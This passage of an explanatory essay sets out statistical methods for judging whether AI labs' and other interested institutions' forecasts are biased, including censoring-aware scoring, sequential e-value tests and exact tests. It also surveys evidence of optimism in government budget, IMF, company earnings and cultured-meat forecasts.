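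Scoring only the predictions whose deadlines have passed creates the opposite problem. Suppose nine people predict a milestone for 2027, 2029 and so on up to 2043, and it arrives in 2035, exactly their average. At the end of 2030, only the two earliest predictions have expired, and both are wrong. The predictions that will turn out to be too late aren't in the record yet. *2025 in AI predictions*, for example, graded 12 predictions about 2025 and found that nine expected too much and one too little. But it warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Its longer list includes Andrew Ng's view that human-level AI is "decades away or longer", which nobody can grade for many years.

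Combining the two rules, so that a prediction enters the record when the event happens or the deadline passes, doesn't solve the problem. Their errors cancel only by chance, and the balance between them changes as the record gets older.

### Scoring every forecast on the same day

The remedy is to choose one date and score every forecast on that date, whether or not its event has happened:

1. Choose the scoring date without looking at the outcomes, and include every forecast made before a fixed earlier date.
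2. From each forecast, read off the probability that the event would happen by the scoring date.
3. Record 1 if it has happened and 0 if it hasn't.
4. Compare the sum of the probabilities with the number of events, and calculate the Brier score as usual.

The table below applies three rules to the same four invented forecasts, five years after they were made. Each assumes a constant yearly chance of the event.

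| Median forecast | What happened | Score only past events | Score only expired dates | Probability of arrival within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Not yet | Left out | Late | 82% |
| 4 years | Not yet | Left out | Late | 58% |
| 10 years | Arrived after 3 years | 7 years early | Left out | 29% |
| 20 years | Not yet | Left out | Left out | 16% |

Scoring only the forecasts whose events have happened leaves one, which was far too slow, while scoring only those whose dates have passed leaves two, both too fast. Scoring all four forecasts on the same day gives an expected 1.9 events by then, and one occurred. If the forecasts' probabilities were correct, the chance of one or no events would be about 34%, so there is no real evidence of bias.

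When Dillon applied this method to all 41 Metaculus questions, what had looked like strong evidence that forecasters expected events too late became weak evidence that they expected them too early. Forecasters had given 11 of the events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Going by the probability bands Dillon reports, they should have expected about six to eight or nine of these to happen, but only four did. Dillon thought one more might deserve to count, which would bring the total to five. Forecasters had given each of the other 30 events less than a 25% chance. Three of those happened, which could be too many or too few depending on the exact probabilities.

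The Brier score remains fair under this method. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) shows that the score works as usual for any date up to which the researcher has observed every case, but provides no information about later dates. To calculate it, the researcher needs probabilities, not just a predicted date.

A survival likelihood makes fuller use of the dates. Medical statisticians developed the approach for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. Each event that has happened contributes the probability density the forecast gave to its actual date, and each open case contributes the probability the forecast gave to the event not having happened yet. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) found that this likelihood consistently gives the true distribution a better score than a false one, whereas several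 popular alternatives do not.

To turn the likelihood into a test of bias, suppose that events really happen at *θ* times the forecast rate. A value below 1 means that the forecasts were too fast. With constant rates, the best estimate is

*θ* = number of events / Σ(forecast yearly rate × years until the event or the scoring date)

A median of *m* years corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.693/*m*. For the four forecasts, the sum is 1.73 + 0.87 + 0.21 + 0.17 = 2.98, so *θ* is 0.34. The two-year forecast contributes the most because its event still hasn't happened after two and a half times the median wait. With only one event, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 2.4, so this method doesn't establish a bias either.

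According to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), common survival scores can stop rewarding honest forecasts when some events (here, milestones) never happen or observation ends too soon. The survival version of the Brier score then favours forecasts that place events too early. This is another reason to prefer the ordinary Brier score on a date that every forecast has reached.

### Claims without a probability

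Claims with words like "could" or "we expect" enter the dataset with a range of probabilities. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, also scored forecasts on probabilities inferred from their wording. Repeating the test across the range shows where the verdict changes. Suppose a lab says "we expect" ten times and three of the events happen:

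| Assumed meaning of "we expect" | Probability of three or fewer successes |
|---|---|
| 40% | 38% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 0.09% |

At the 5% level, this record shows that the lab predicted progress too early only if "we expect" meant more than about 61%. A reader who thinks it meant 80% and one who thinks it meant 50% will therefore reach different conclusions, and can see why. Forecasters occasionally state the probability they mean. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Aidan McLau as saying that an OpenAI model was "likely (p=.6)" to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Three successes in ten claims made at that probability would just miss the 5% threshold.

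A forecast that says "could" is much harder to refute. Even if all ten events failed to happen, the test would reject only the readings of "could" that mean a probability above about 26%. A company that always says "could" can be wrong repeatedly without showing bias, so these claims belong in a separate group from claims that use "will" or "expect".

### Checking the record as outcomes arrive

People will want to check a lab's record after every major release, as outcomes arrive. Ordinary tests aren't valid for repeated checks, because each one is another chance to find a bias that isn't there. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts and applied a standard test at the 5% level. When they also tested after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rose to 12%.

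Their alternative uses e-values, which work like bets against the forecaster. The researcher starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each claim at odds that are fair if the stated probability is right. If the forecaster is calibrated, the stake is not expected to grow, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check the stake after every outcome and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

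For the lab's ten claims at 70%, suppose that before seeing any outcomes the researcher decides to bet as if the true chance were 50%. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. If the lab is right, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 1.67 = 1. After three successes and seven failures, the stake is

0.71³ × 1.67⁷ ≈ 13

(using the unrounded multipliers), which is not enough to reject calibration unless the stake passed 20 along the way. It would have done so if the first six claims had all failed. By contrast, the binomial test gave a probability of 1%. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that being able to stop at any time reduces the test's power. The result also depends on the choice of bet. Betting as if the true chance were 40% would have ended with a stake of 24. A researcher who is unsure which bet to use can divide the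 stake among several, as long as they settle the division in advance.

Henzi and Ziegel designed their method to compare two forecasters, so it could test a lab against an independent group. If the lab repeatedly gives claims an 80% chance and the independents give them 40%, the independents have the better expected Brier score when the true chance is below 60%, the midpoint. In their weather example, Henzi and Ziegel bet on a probability three quarters of the way from the favoured forecast to its rival. Here, that would be 50% if the lab's forecast is the favoured one. Each failed claim would then multiply the stake by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which is the chance of failure at 50% divided by the chance at 60%. The stake would take 14 failures in a row to reach 20 times its starting value.

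Simple multiplication assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast is made, but AI forecasts often overlap. A lab that makes one-year forecasts every quarter has four open at a time. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes a correction that runs a separate series of bets for each set of non-overlapping forecasts and averages the highest stakes they reach. With four series, the average has to reach about 75 instead of 20.

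Sequential tests also show when a forecaster went wrong. Grob and colleagues found that some inflation models failed mainly during particular episodes, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic price surge in the euro area. Tests of the whole period often missed these failures.

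## How much can a few dozen forecasts show?

Most records of AI forecasts are too short to prove a bias, even when the forecaster has one. A test's power is the probability that it detects a bias that exists. When power is low, a finding of "no significant bias" is weak evidence that the forecaster is unbiased.

### The power of a sign test

The sign test looks only at the direction of each error. If a lab's predicted dates are unbiased medians, each milestone is as likely to come late as early, like heads and tails. For ten independent forecasts, the chance of nine or more errors in the same direction is

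2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 2.1%

For eight or more it is 10.9%, so a test at the 5% level needs nine. Now suppose the lab really is too fast, and 70% of its milestones come late. The probability that at least nine out of ten do so is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 15%

The test would miss this bias 85% of the time. Longer records do better:

| Independent forecasts | Errors needed in one direction | Power if 60% come late | Power if 70% come late | Power if 80% come late |
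|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 30 | 21 | 18% | 59% | 94% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% | 99% |

With fewer than six forecasts, the test cannot reach significance at the 5% level, because even five errors in the same direction would occur by chance one time in 16. Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the bias. With ten forecasts, a lab's result is significant only if at least nine errors go the same way, so if the true share is 70%, the observed share in a significant result will be too high.

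### Why 30 forecasts may be worth three

The table assumes that forecast errors are independent, but if AI progress speeds up overall, nearly every forecast can be too slow at once. Similarly, a single advance could have raised all four benchmark scores in 2025.

If each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average of *n* errors is

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The average is therefore only as precise as one based on a smaller number of independent forecasts, called the effective sample size:

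*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 30 forecasts with a correlation of *ρ* = 0.3, the effective number of independent forecasts is 30/9.7, or about 3.1. Collecting 300 forecasts raises it only to 3.3, and it can never exceed 1/*ρ*. If there were no bias, an ordinary t-test on the 30 forecasts would still find one nearly 60% of the time, because the test estimates uncertainty from the spread of the errors, and a shock that moves them all together doesn't change that spread.

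Government forecasts have the same problem. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, examined 323 one-year-ahead economic growth forecasts by 26 governments. The forecasts were too high by 0.47 percentage points on average, but the standard error, allowing for shocks common to many countries, was 0.49. A single worldwide recession could have produced most of the error. When Frankel and Schreger compared the official forecasts with private ones instead of outcomes, the shared shocks cancelled and the standard error fell to 0.03.

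### Overlapping horizons

The errors in a lab's forecasts are also correlated when the forecasts' horizons overlap. Events between April 2025 and January 2026 can affect the errors of both a forecast made in January 2025 for January 2026 and one made in April 2025 for April 2026. Krüger and Plett (2022), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, show in a model of economic growth that two errors are usually dependent if the periods from forecast to outcome overlap, and independent otherwise. Their German data contain 1,307 forecast errors but only 32 years of outcomes.

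Take a lab that makes a one-year forecast every quarter for five years. If news arrives evenly, neighbouring errors share three quarters of their news and have a correlation of 0.75. For forecasts two and three quarters apart, the correlations are 0.5 and 0.25. The effective size of the sample of 20 is

20 / [1 + 2 × (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.25)] = 5.3

which is about what the lab would have achieved by forecasting once a year.

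The usual remedy is a Newey–West standard error, which estimates the correlations between nearby errors and adjusts for them. In short samples the adjustment tends to be too small, because the method ignores correlations between distant errors and underestimates the rest. The usual critical value of 1.96 also doesn't allow for uncertainty in the standard error itself. In *HAR Inference*, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018) simulated regressions with no real effect and 200 observations, as many as a lab would produce in 50 years of quarterly forecasts. Textbook Newey–West tests at the 5% level found an effect 8.8% of the time when the autocorrelation was 0.3, and 18% of the time when it was 0.7. Including correlations over longer gaps and raising the critical values cut the 18% to 10.8%.

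Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, worked with samples of 40, for which their preferred settings imply a critical value of about 2.41. They checked whether US economists had predicted the current quarter's unemployment rate better than a simple "no change" forecast between 2007 and 2016. A standard test that ignored autocorrelation gave a statistic of 2.83, which appeared to be strong evidence of skill. Allowing for autocorrelation reduced it to 1.81, which was not significant. *The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026), a finance paper with overlapping horizons, simulates its own critical values, which range from 2.13 to 2.73. A researcher with 20 or 30 AI forecasts should use fixed-smoothing critical values, simulate their own, or avoid estimating the correlations at all.

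### Exact tests

The sign test needs no estimate of the standard error. Its probabilities come from counting, so they are correct in a sample of any size. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is similar but also uses the sizes of the errors. The researcher ranks the errors by size, ignoring their direction, then adds up the ranks separately for each direction.

Say ten milestones miss their dates by these numbers of months, where a plus sign means late:

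+3, +4, +5, +6, +7, +8, +9, +12, −1, −2

The sign test counts eight late milestones and two early ones, which gives a p-value of 10.9%. The Wilcoxon test also ranks the misses by size. The two early milestones had the smallest misses, so their ranks are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of directions, five give a total of 3 or less. Doubling this to cover both directions gives a p-value of 10/1,024, or about 1%. The Wilcoxon test therefore rejects the hypothesis of no bias, while the sign test does not.

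Unlike the sign test, the Wilcoxon test assumes that errors are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Errors about dates rarely are, because a milestone predicted for next year can come at most a year early but could come ten years late.

Exact tests can strengthen the evidence from regressions as well as weaken it. Campbell and Ghysels (1995), in *Federal Budget Projections*, applied exact tests to the Office of Management and Budget's one-year-ahead projections for 1969–1990, covering the whole US federal budget and several important accounts. The tests confirmed the bias that regressions had suggested in spending forecasts, but found fewer biased series among the revenue forecasts than the regressions had. They also gave more support than the regressions to the view that the projections ignored available information.

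Their companion paper on Canada, *An Empirical Analysis of the Canadian Budget Process* (Campbell and Ghysels, 1995), had even less data, with 17 annual forecasts for most of its 12 series and 11 for the rest. Regressions indicated bias in forecasts of excise tax, total revenue and the deficit, but the exact tests suggested that the errors in these series were lopsided rather than biased. The only strong evidence of bias was for corporate tax, where the forecasts were mostly too high.

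They also simulated samples of 20 errors to measure how much power the exact tests lose compared with the t-test. With normally distributed errors, which favour the t-test, the Wilcoxon test lost hardly any power and the sign test lost fairly little. Both clearly beat the t-test when there were occasional extreme errors, and they also did better when the last five errors were much more scattered than the first 15. But when the errors were lopsided and had a median of zero, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test both detected bias too often. Errors in AI timeline forecasts are probably lopsided and sometimes extreme, so the sign test is the safest first choice.

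### Clusters and permutations

Exact tests still need independent errors. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (2021) allows each error to have a different distribution, but not to depend on the others. The simplest solution is to group the forecasts so that the average errors of the groups are roughly independent. A researcher with 60 one-year forecasts from six years can average the errors within each year and apply the sign test to the six averages. The test would reject the hypothesis of no bias at the 5% level only if all six averages had the same sign.

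Errors may also cluster by speaker, because the same executive may predict dates that are too early year after year. To allow for clustering by both speaker and period, a researcher can calculate the variance of the average error with clusters by speaker, add the variance with clusters by period, and subtract the variance for independent forecasts, which the sum counts twice. This method needs many speakers and many periods. In simulations reported in *Standard Errors for Panel Data Models with Unknown Clusters* (2019), every method rejected true null hypotheses too often when samples were small and errors were very persistent.

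A permutation test can check whether labs differ from other forecasters. It assumes that being a lab makes no difference, so the label "lab" could be reassigned to any of the forecasters. For example, five labs and five independent groups might all predict the same milestones, which gives each forecaster an average predicted date. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten are called labs. If all five real labs have earlier averages than all five independent groups, only that split and its reverse are as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.8%. Shuffling whole forecasters rather than single predictions accounts for each forecaster's general tendency to predict early or late. But if lab leaders copy each other's dates, the five labs can't be counted as five separate cases.

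D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, tried to separate skill from luck among 309 participants in a survey of US economists. In some quarters nearly all the participants erred in the same direction, so the researchers divided each squared error by the average for that quarter. They then randomly reassigned the errors among each quarter's participants, 1,000 times. For current-quarter growth, the forecaster who did better than 95% of the others had a score of 0.249, where 1 is average and lower is better. Random reassignment usually gave the person in that position a score between 0.156 and 0.326. The best performers were mostly no better than luck would produce, although a minority of forecasters were worse than bad luck could explain. Skill may be easier to detect in probability forecasts than in single-number forecasts, since Clements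 (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better*, ran a similar test on probabilities and found that some individuals really were better.

### Searching for the worst forecaster

A journalist who wants an example of a biased executive can look through many records and report the worst. If 20 unbiased executives each make ten independent forecasts, the chance that at least one has nine or more errors in the same direction is

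1 − (1 − 0.0215)²⁰ = 35%

Searching by type of milestone as well, such as coding, robots and revenue, raises it further.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Campbell and Ghysels used it when they checked three past values of an economic indicator, and counted a result as significant at level *α* only if its probability was below *α*/3. Testing 20 executives lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.25%, so all ten of an executive's errors must go the same way, instead of nine out of ten. If 70% of an executive's milestones come late, all ten will be late less than 3% of the time.

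A correction this severe makes it almost impossible to identify a biased individual from ten forecasts. Choosing one main hypothesis in advance, such as "the labs' dates are too early on average", and testing it once on everyone's forecasts is much better. The researcher has to count every comparison that could have been reported as the main result, including those that found nothing.

### Estimating one executive's bias

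Pooling everyone's forecasts gives a more precise average but hides differences between speakers. Estimating each speaker separately preserves the differences but leaves a handful of forecasts for each. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that speakers' true biases vary around a common average *μ* with standard deviation *τ*, and that each speaker's errors scatter around their own bias with standard deviation *σ*. If *σ* and *τ* are known, the best estimate for a speaker with *n* independent forecasts is

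*w* × (speaker's average error) + (1 − *w*) × *μ*, where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose the average speaker is three months too fast, *τ* is four months and *σ* is 12 months. An executive's milestones have come 15 months late on average:

| Number of forecasts | Weight on the executive's own record | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 6.7 months |
| 16 | 64% | 10.7 months |
| 64 | 88% | 13.5 months |

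With four forecasts, shrinkage removes more than two thirds of the executive's apparent excess over the average speaker. The 95% interval is about 0 to 13 months, compared with 3 to 27 months for the separate estimate. An official correcting this executive's next prediction should add about seven months rather than 15. Shrinkage also helps with searches for the worst forecaster, because it most strongly adjusts extreme averages based on few forecasts.

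The result depends heavily on *τ*, which the researcher has to estimate from how much speakers' averages vary beyond chance. If *τ* is zero, every speaker gets the pooled estimate, and as *τ* grows very large, each speaker's estimate approaches their own average. Five labs provide little information about *τ*, so the researcher needs to repeat the calculation with several plausible values. The model also needs a term for each year's shared shock, because otherwise a surprising year will look like a bias common to all the speakers.

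### How long would it take?

The table below shows how much data a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the 5% significance level. The calculations use three assumptions: errors have a standard deviation of 12 months, errors in the same year have a correlation of 0.3, and errors in different years are independent. The researcher averages each year's errors and applies a t-test to the yearly averages.

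| True bias | Forecasts needed if all were independent | Years needed with 3 forecasts a year | With 10 a year | With 30 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 months | 34 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 months | 128 | 69 | 49 | 43 |

Collecting more forecasts each year soon stops helping much. To detect a six-month bias, collecting 30 forecasts a year instead of ten triples the work but shortens data collection by only one year. Ten forecasts a year over four years, such as 2023 to 2026, would reliably reveal only a bias of about 15 months or more.

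In a workable design, five labs would each predict two quantities every January for the end of that year. The forecast periods would not overlap, and every outcome would be known within weeks of the year's end. Dividing each error by the usual rate of progress converts it into months. For example, if a benchmark gains 20 points a year, a forecast that is five points too low is three months too slow.

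Six years of this could detect a one-year bias. Detecting a six-month bias would take 14 years, and few people would expect a lab's bias to stay the same for that long. In *Evaluating Government Budget Forecasts*, Ericsson and Martinez use an invented forecaster to show how a changing bias can be missed. The forecaster predicts too much debt in the first half of the record and too little in the second, so the average error is about zero. In a separate study of real forecasts of US federal debt from 1984 to 2012, Ericsson found that standard tests usually missed large biases that changed over time, particularly when the economy entered or left a recession.

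Comparing the labs with independent forecasters who predict the same quantities would be quicker, because surprises that affect both groups cancel out. Under the same assumptions, about 25 lab forecasts would be enough to detect a six-month difference, and five labs could supply them in three years. This estimate also assumes that each lab's outlook varies from one forecast to the next. If a lab's outlook persists, the number of labs matters more than the number of forecasts.

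## Do institutions with a stake in the outcome forecast optimistically?

No AI lab has a forecasting record long enough to test properly, but governments, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and listed companies do. They also benefit from good news, so their records show how much a stake in the outcome can distort a forecast, and when. An "optimistic" forecast is one that predicted higher growth or profits than actually occurred.

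### Government budgets

A finance ministry that forecasts a surplus can put off raising taxes or cutting spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European, with actual outcomes. On average, governments overstated both economic growth and the budget balance (revenue minus spending), and overstated them more in longer-range forecasts. The table gives the budget figures as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP).

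| Forecast horizon | Budget balance overstated by | Growth overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| 2 years | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| 3 years | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

Wrong growth forecasts explain part of the budget errors. Each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP. American and British forecasts made three years ahead overstated the budget balance by about 3% of GDP. That is roughly the size of the two countries' average deficits, so both governments were in effect repeatedly forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

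The bias was larger in booms. For each percent that GDP was above its long-run trend when a government made its forecast, the three-year budget forecast was too high by another 0.29% of GDP. Hindsight could exaggerate this result, because a year looks more like a boom if a slump follows it. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found the same pattern in European data. The pattern generally held when they measured booms by recent growth instead, which forecasters could have known. Frankel also found more optimism than usual in slumps, so governments seem to have expected booms to last and slumps to end quickly.

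Countries that use the euro have a further reason to forecast small deficits, because they have promised to keep deficits below 3% of GDP and risk sanctions or embarrassment if they don't. Frankel and Schreger estimate that, among European governments already over that limit, those using the euro were more optimistic than the others by about 1.8% of GDP one year ahead and 2.2% two years ahead. Before the 2008 financial crisis, euro governments only once forecast a deficit above 3% two years ahead, although their actual deficits often exceeded that limit.

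The effect of the limit is hard to separate from the effect of having a large deficit. When Frankel and Schreger allowed euro governments' bias to rise with the size of the deficit, the extra effect of being over the limit fell to 0.2% of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and was no longer statistically significant. Better evidence that the limit itself mattered is that these governments almost never forecast deficits above 3% of GDP.

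### Private forecasts as a yardstick

Many of these records begin around 1999, so the 2008 crisis has a large influence on them. Frankel and Schreger's 2016 comparison with private economists, which cancels out such shared shocks, has four steps:

1. Take the average private forecast from Consensus Economics, a company that surveys private forecasters every month.
2. Match each official forecast with a private forecast of the same quantity, made no more than two months earlier or later.
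3. Subtract the private forecast from the official one and test whether the average gap is zero.
4. Once the outcome is known, check whether the gap predicted the government's error.

The third step needs no outcomes, which is why it works with short records. The amount by which an official forecast is too high has two parts:

official − outcome = (private − outcome) + (official − private)

A shared shock affects only the first part. The table shows the average of each part, in percent of GDP for budgets and percentage points for growth, with standard errors in brackets.

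| Forecast | Official too high by | Private too high by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, 1 year | 0.34 (0.34) | 0.08 (0.34) | 0.26 (0.08) |
| Budget balance, 2 years | 1.06 (0.54) | 0.58 (0.55) | 0.48 (0.09) |
| Growth, 1 year | 0.47 (0.49) | 0.30 (0.48) | 0.16 (0.03) |
| Growth, 2 years | 1.24 (0.74) | 1.11 (0.74) | 0.14 (0.05) |

None of the errors in the official forecasts differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, but all four gaps between the official and private forecasts do. Governments were more optimistic than private economists, though the outcomes alone were not enough to show that governments were biased.

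An error that grows with the forecast horizon is not, by itself, a sign that the forecaster has a stake in the outcome. Official growth forecasts were much too high two years ahead, but private ones were nearly as bad, and both were too high on average in all 29 countries with two-year data. The gap between official and private forecasts did not widen with the horizon for growth, although it nearly doubled for budgets.

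For the fourth step, which shows whose forecast deserves more weight, Frankel and Schreger ran the regression

official − outcome = *a* + *b* × (official − private) + *e*

Rearranging it gives the best prediction of the outcome:

(1 − *b*) × official + *b* × private − *a*

So *b* is the weight to give the private forecast. A value of 0 means the private forecast adds nothing to the official one, and a value of 1 means the reverse. For growth one year ahead, *b* was 0.68 after Frankel and Schreger removed shocks common to all countries in a given year, so the private forecast should have received about two thirds of the weight. For budgets two years ahead, *b* was 1.2, with a standard error of 0.6, so the official forecast may have added nothing. For budgets one year ahead, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

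The private forecasts were most helpful for identifying which governments were habitually optimistic. Greece forecast faster growth than private economists in 11 years out of 12, and its forecasts turned out to be among the most biased. Private economists were also willing to predict euro-area deficits above the 3% limit, which strengthens the case that the limit distorted the official forecasts.

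The same steps would work for AI labs. Suppose a lab predicts that its next model will score 90% on a benchmark, and independent forecasters predict 80%. If the model scores 70%, the lab's forecast was 20 points too high, but only 10 of those points are specific to the lab, because the independent forecast was also 10 points too high. If the model scores 95%, the lab was closer, and the gap between the two forecasts reflected better judgement or information. The forecasts would have to be made closer together in time than in economics, because a single announcement can move AI forecasts a long way, as the o3 announcement did in the AI Digest survey.

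### IMF loans

When the IMF lends to a country in difficulty, its staff and the government negotiate the growth forecast that the loan programme is based on. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Forecasts in the Context of IMF-Supported Programs* examined 103 programmes with forecasts from 2002 to 2011. Short-term growth forecasts were significantly optimistic only for exceptionally large loans, which made up less than 15% of the programmes but more than 85% of the money. For other loans, the forecasts were either pessimistic or showed no significant bias.

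Bias that grows with the stakes would produce this pattern, but the largest loans also tend to go to countries in severe crises, where forecasting is hardest. IMF staff often reduced or even reversed the bias at the first review, about three months into the programme, while private forecasters were slower to revise their forecasts.

In the same large programmes, forecasts of the budget balance were too pessimistic. The government had to meet a target for the deficit but not for growth, so a pessimistic budget forecast gave it some room for error. Frankel describes a similar change in Canada, which underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s but overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to avoid missing a balanced-budget target. Companies have the same motive when they set their profit guidance low so that they can beat it. An AI lab might therefore overestimate its speed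 of progress in predictions meant to impress people, but underestimate it when setting targets that its board will check.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Growth and Adjustment Outcomes of IMF-Supported Programs* later found more widespread optimism. Initial forecasts for 114 programmes overstated annual growth by an average of 1.3 percentage points for regular loans and 0.5 points for cheaper loans to poor countries. These forecasts assume that governments do everything they agreed to, so some of the optimism may come from governments that did not. The evaluation also cites a 2018 IMF review that attributed about a quarter of the short-run bias to underestimating how much spending cuts and other adjustments would slow growth, and another quarter to wrong forecasts of conditions abroad. AI labs' forecasts can depend on similar assumptions, such as that the lab will get all the chips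 and money it has planned for, and a coder should record any that are stated.

### Company earnings

Managers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings are easier to study than AI predictions, because researchers can check each one against audited accounts within about a year. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2002) examined whether managers skew their forecasts more when investors are less able to detect it. They used 955 forecasts that 600 American companies made between 1996 and 2000, on average about six months before the end of the financial year.

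If a company's earnings are stable, a large error looks suspicious. If they are volatile, an honest error and a deliberate one look the same. Rogers and Stocken therefore measured how difficult each company's earnings were to predict, using five indicators that included disagreement among stock analysts and the width of the range the manager gave. They then tested two motives:

- **Survival.** Managers of companies in financial distress have reason to promise a recovery. They were more optimistic than managers of healthy companies when earnings were hard to predict (*t* = 9.0).
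- **Keeping rivals out.** Companies in industries dominated by a few firms have reason to make their market look unattractive. They were more pessimistic than other companies when earnings were hard to predict (*t* = −3.3).

The first result might have an innocent explanation, because struggling companies with volatile earnings may suffer more bad surprises. That would not explain why companies in concentrated industries erred in the opposite direction. In the version published in 2005, Rogers and Stocken also examined incentives from lawsuits and from managers' trading in their own companies' shares.

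Companies' forecasts, like governments', were more optimistic when made further ahead. But a company's last forecast error did not significantly predict its next one (*t* = 1.5). Someone correcting a company's forecast may therefore learn more from the company's current incentives than from its last error.

Investors applied about the right discount to forecasts that were better than analysts expected. They initially took worse-than-expected forecasts at face value, although these were just as optimistic relative to eventual earnings. Share prices corrected for this only over the following weeks. "There is a lot of academic work arguing that bad news is more credible", Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton, but he considered that work poorly founded. Readers of AI forecasts could make the same mistake if they trust a prediction because it is more cautious than they expected.

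Other studies have found little or no average bias in company forecasts. Rogers and Stocken cite Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, who found that the average errors of computer and drug companies were indistinguishable from zero in the first year after a 1995 law made it harder to sue over forecasts. They also cite Richard Frankel, McNichols and Wilson, who found no bias when companies were about to raise money, which is when the threat of lawsuits is severe. Disclosure rules may also reduce bias. Since 2000, American companies have had to give their forecasts to the public rather than to selected analysts, and research by Hurwitz, reported in Kiplinger's *Bad News on Earnings?*, found that this made good-news forecasts less optimistic.

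The evidence on stock analysts is also mixed. Many of them work for brokers that profit when customers buy shares, and early studies found their earnings forecasts too optimistic. Keane and Runkle (1998), cited by Rogers and Stocken, found no bias. They attributed the earlier results partly to correlated errors and partly to asset write-downs, which reduce reported profits but which analysts deliberately leave out of their forecasts. In Rogers and Stocken's own sample, the analysts' average forecasts were too optimistic.

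### Start-ups and cultured meat

Earnings forecasts are about an existing business, whereas AI labs predict what a technology they are still developing will be able to do. Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, is a closer match. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (Dullaghan, 2021) collected 273 predictions, mostly from companies in the industry. Of the 84 whose outcomes were known, 75 were wrong. Sixty-five of those 84 were about when cultured meat would reach the market, and of these, nine were right and 56 were too early.

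Four of the nine successes were weak. Three said a product was "at least" some number of years away, which would have been true however late it came. The fourth was a company's announcement that it would start selling a chicken nugget that same week. A January 2022 update to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* added 25 market predictions that had since come due, of which one was right and 24 were too early.

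However, these totals cover only predictions that had come due, which overstates how often forecasters were too fast. Dullaghan's original count left out 113 market predictions that were still open. If all those still open after the update eventually proved right or too slow, 80 of the 178 predictions (45%) would have been too fast, about the share expected from unbiased median forecasts. This assumption is extreme because only 18 of the 113 were for dates more than five years ahead, and nearly all of the first 25 failed. The predictions also come from a small industry facing the same technical problems, so they are far from 178 independent tests. Dullaghan warns that the sample is probably not representative and that many of the predictions are too vague to grade with confidence.

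Independent forecasts can be biased too. In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* was much more pessimistic than the companies had been. According to *Rethinking the Future of Cultured Meat*, two outside evaluators thought the 2022 forecasts probably underestimated the technology, partly because they used few forecasters and contained a units error. If independent forecasts underestimate the pace of AI progress, a well-calibrated lab will seem too optimistic by comparison.

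### Do independent forecasting bodies help?

One proposed remedy for official optimism is to have someone else make the forecasts. Some European countries have independent bodies that publish their own budget forecasts. Among euro governments over the 3% deficit limit, Frankel and Schreger estimate that official forecasts were less biased where such a body existed, by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead. No EU country had to use the independent forecasts, so their publication alone may have restrained governments. But Frankel and Schreger point out that governments that care about honest forecasts may also be more likely to set up such a body.

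Frankel's main example of success is Chile. Under rules introduced in 2000, two panels of experts estimate the economy's long-run trend and the long-run price of copper, an important export, and the government must base its budget target on their estimates. Chile's one-year forecasts were too low on average, by 0.8 points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance, and they did not become more optimistic in booms. But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for at most ten of those 33 years.

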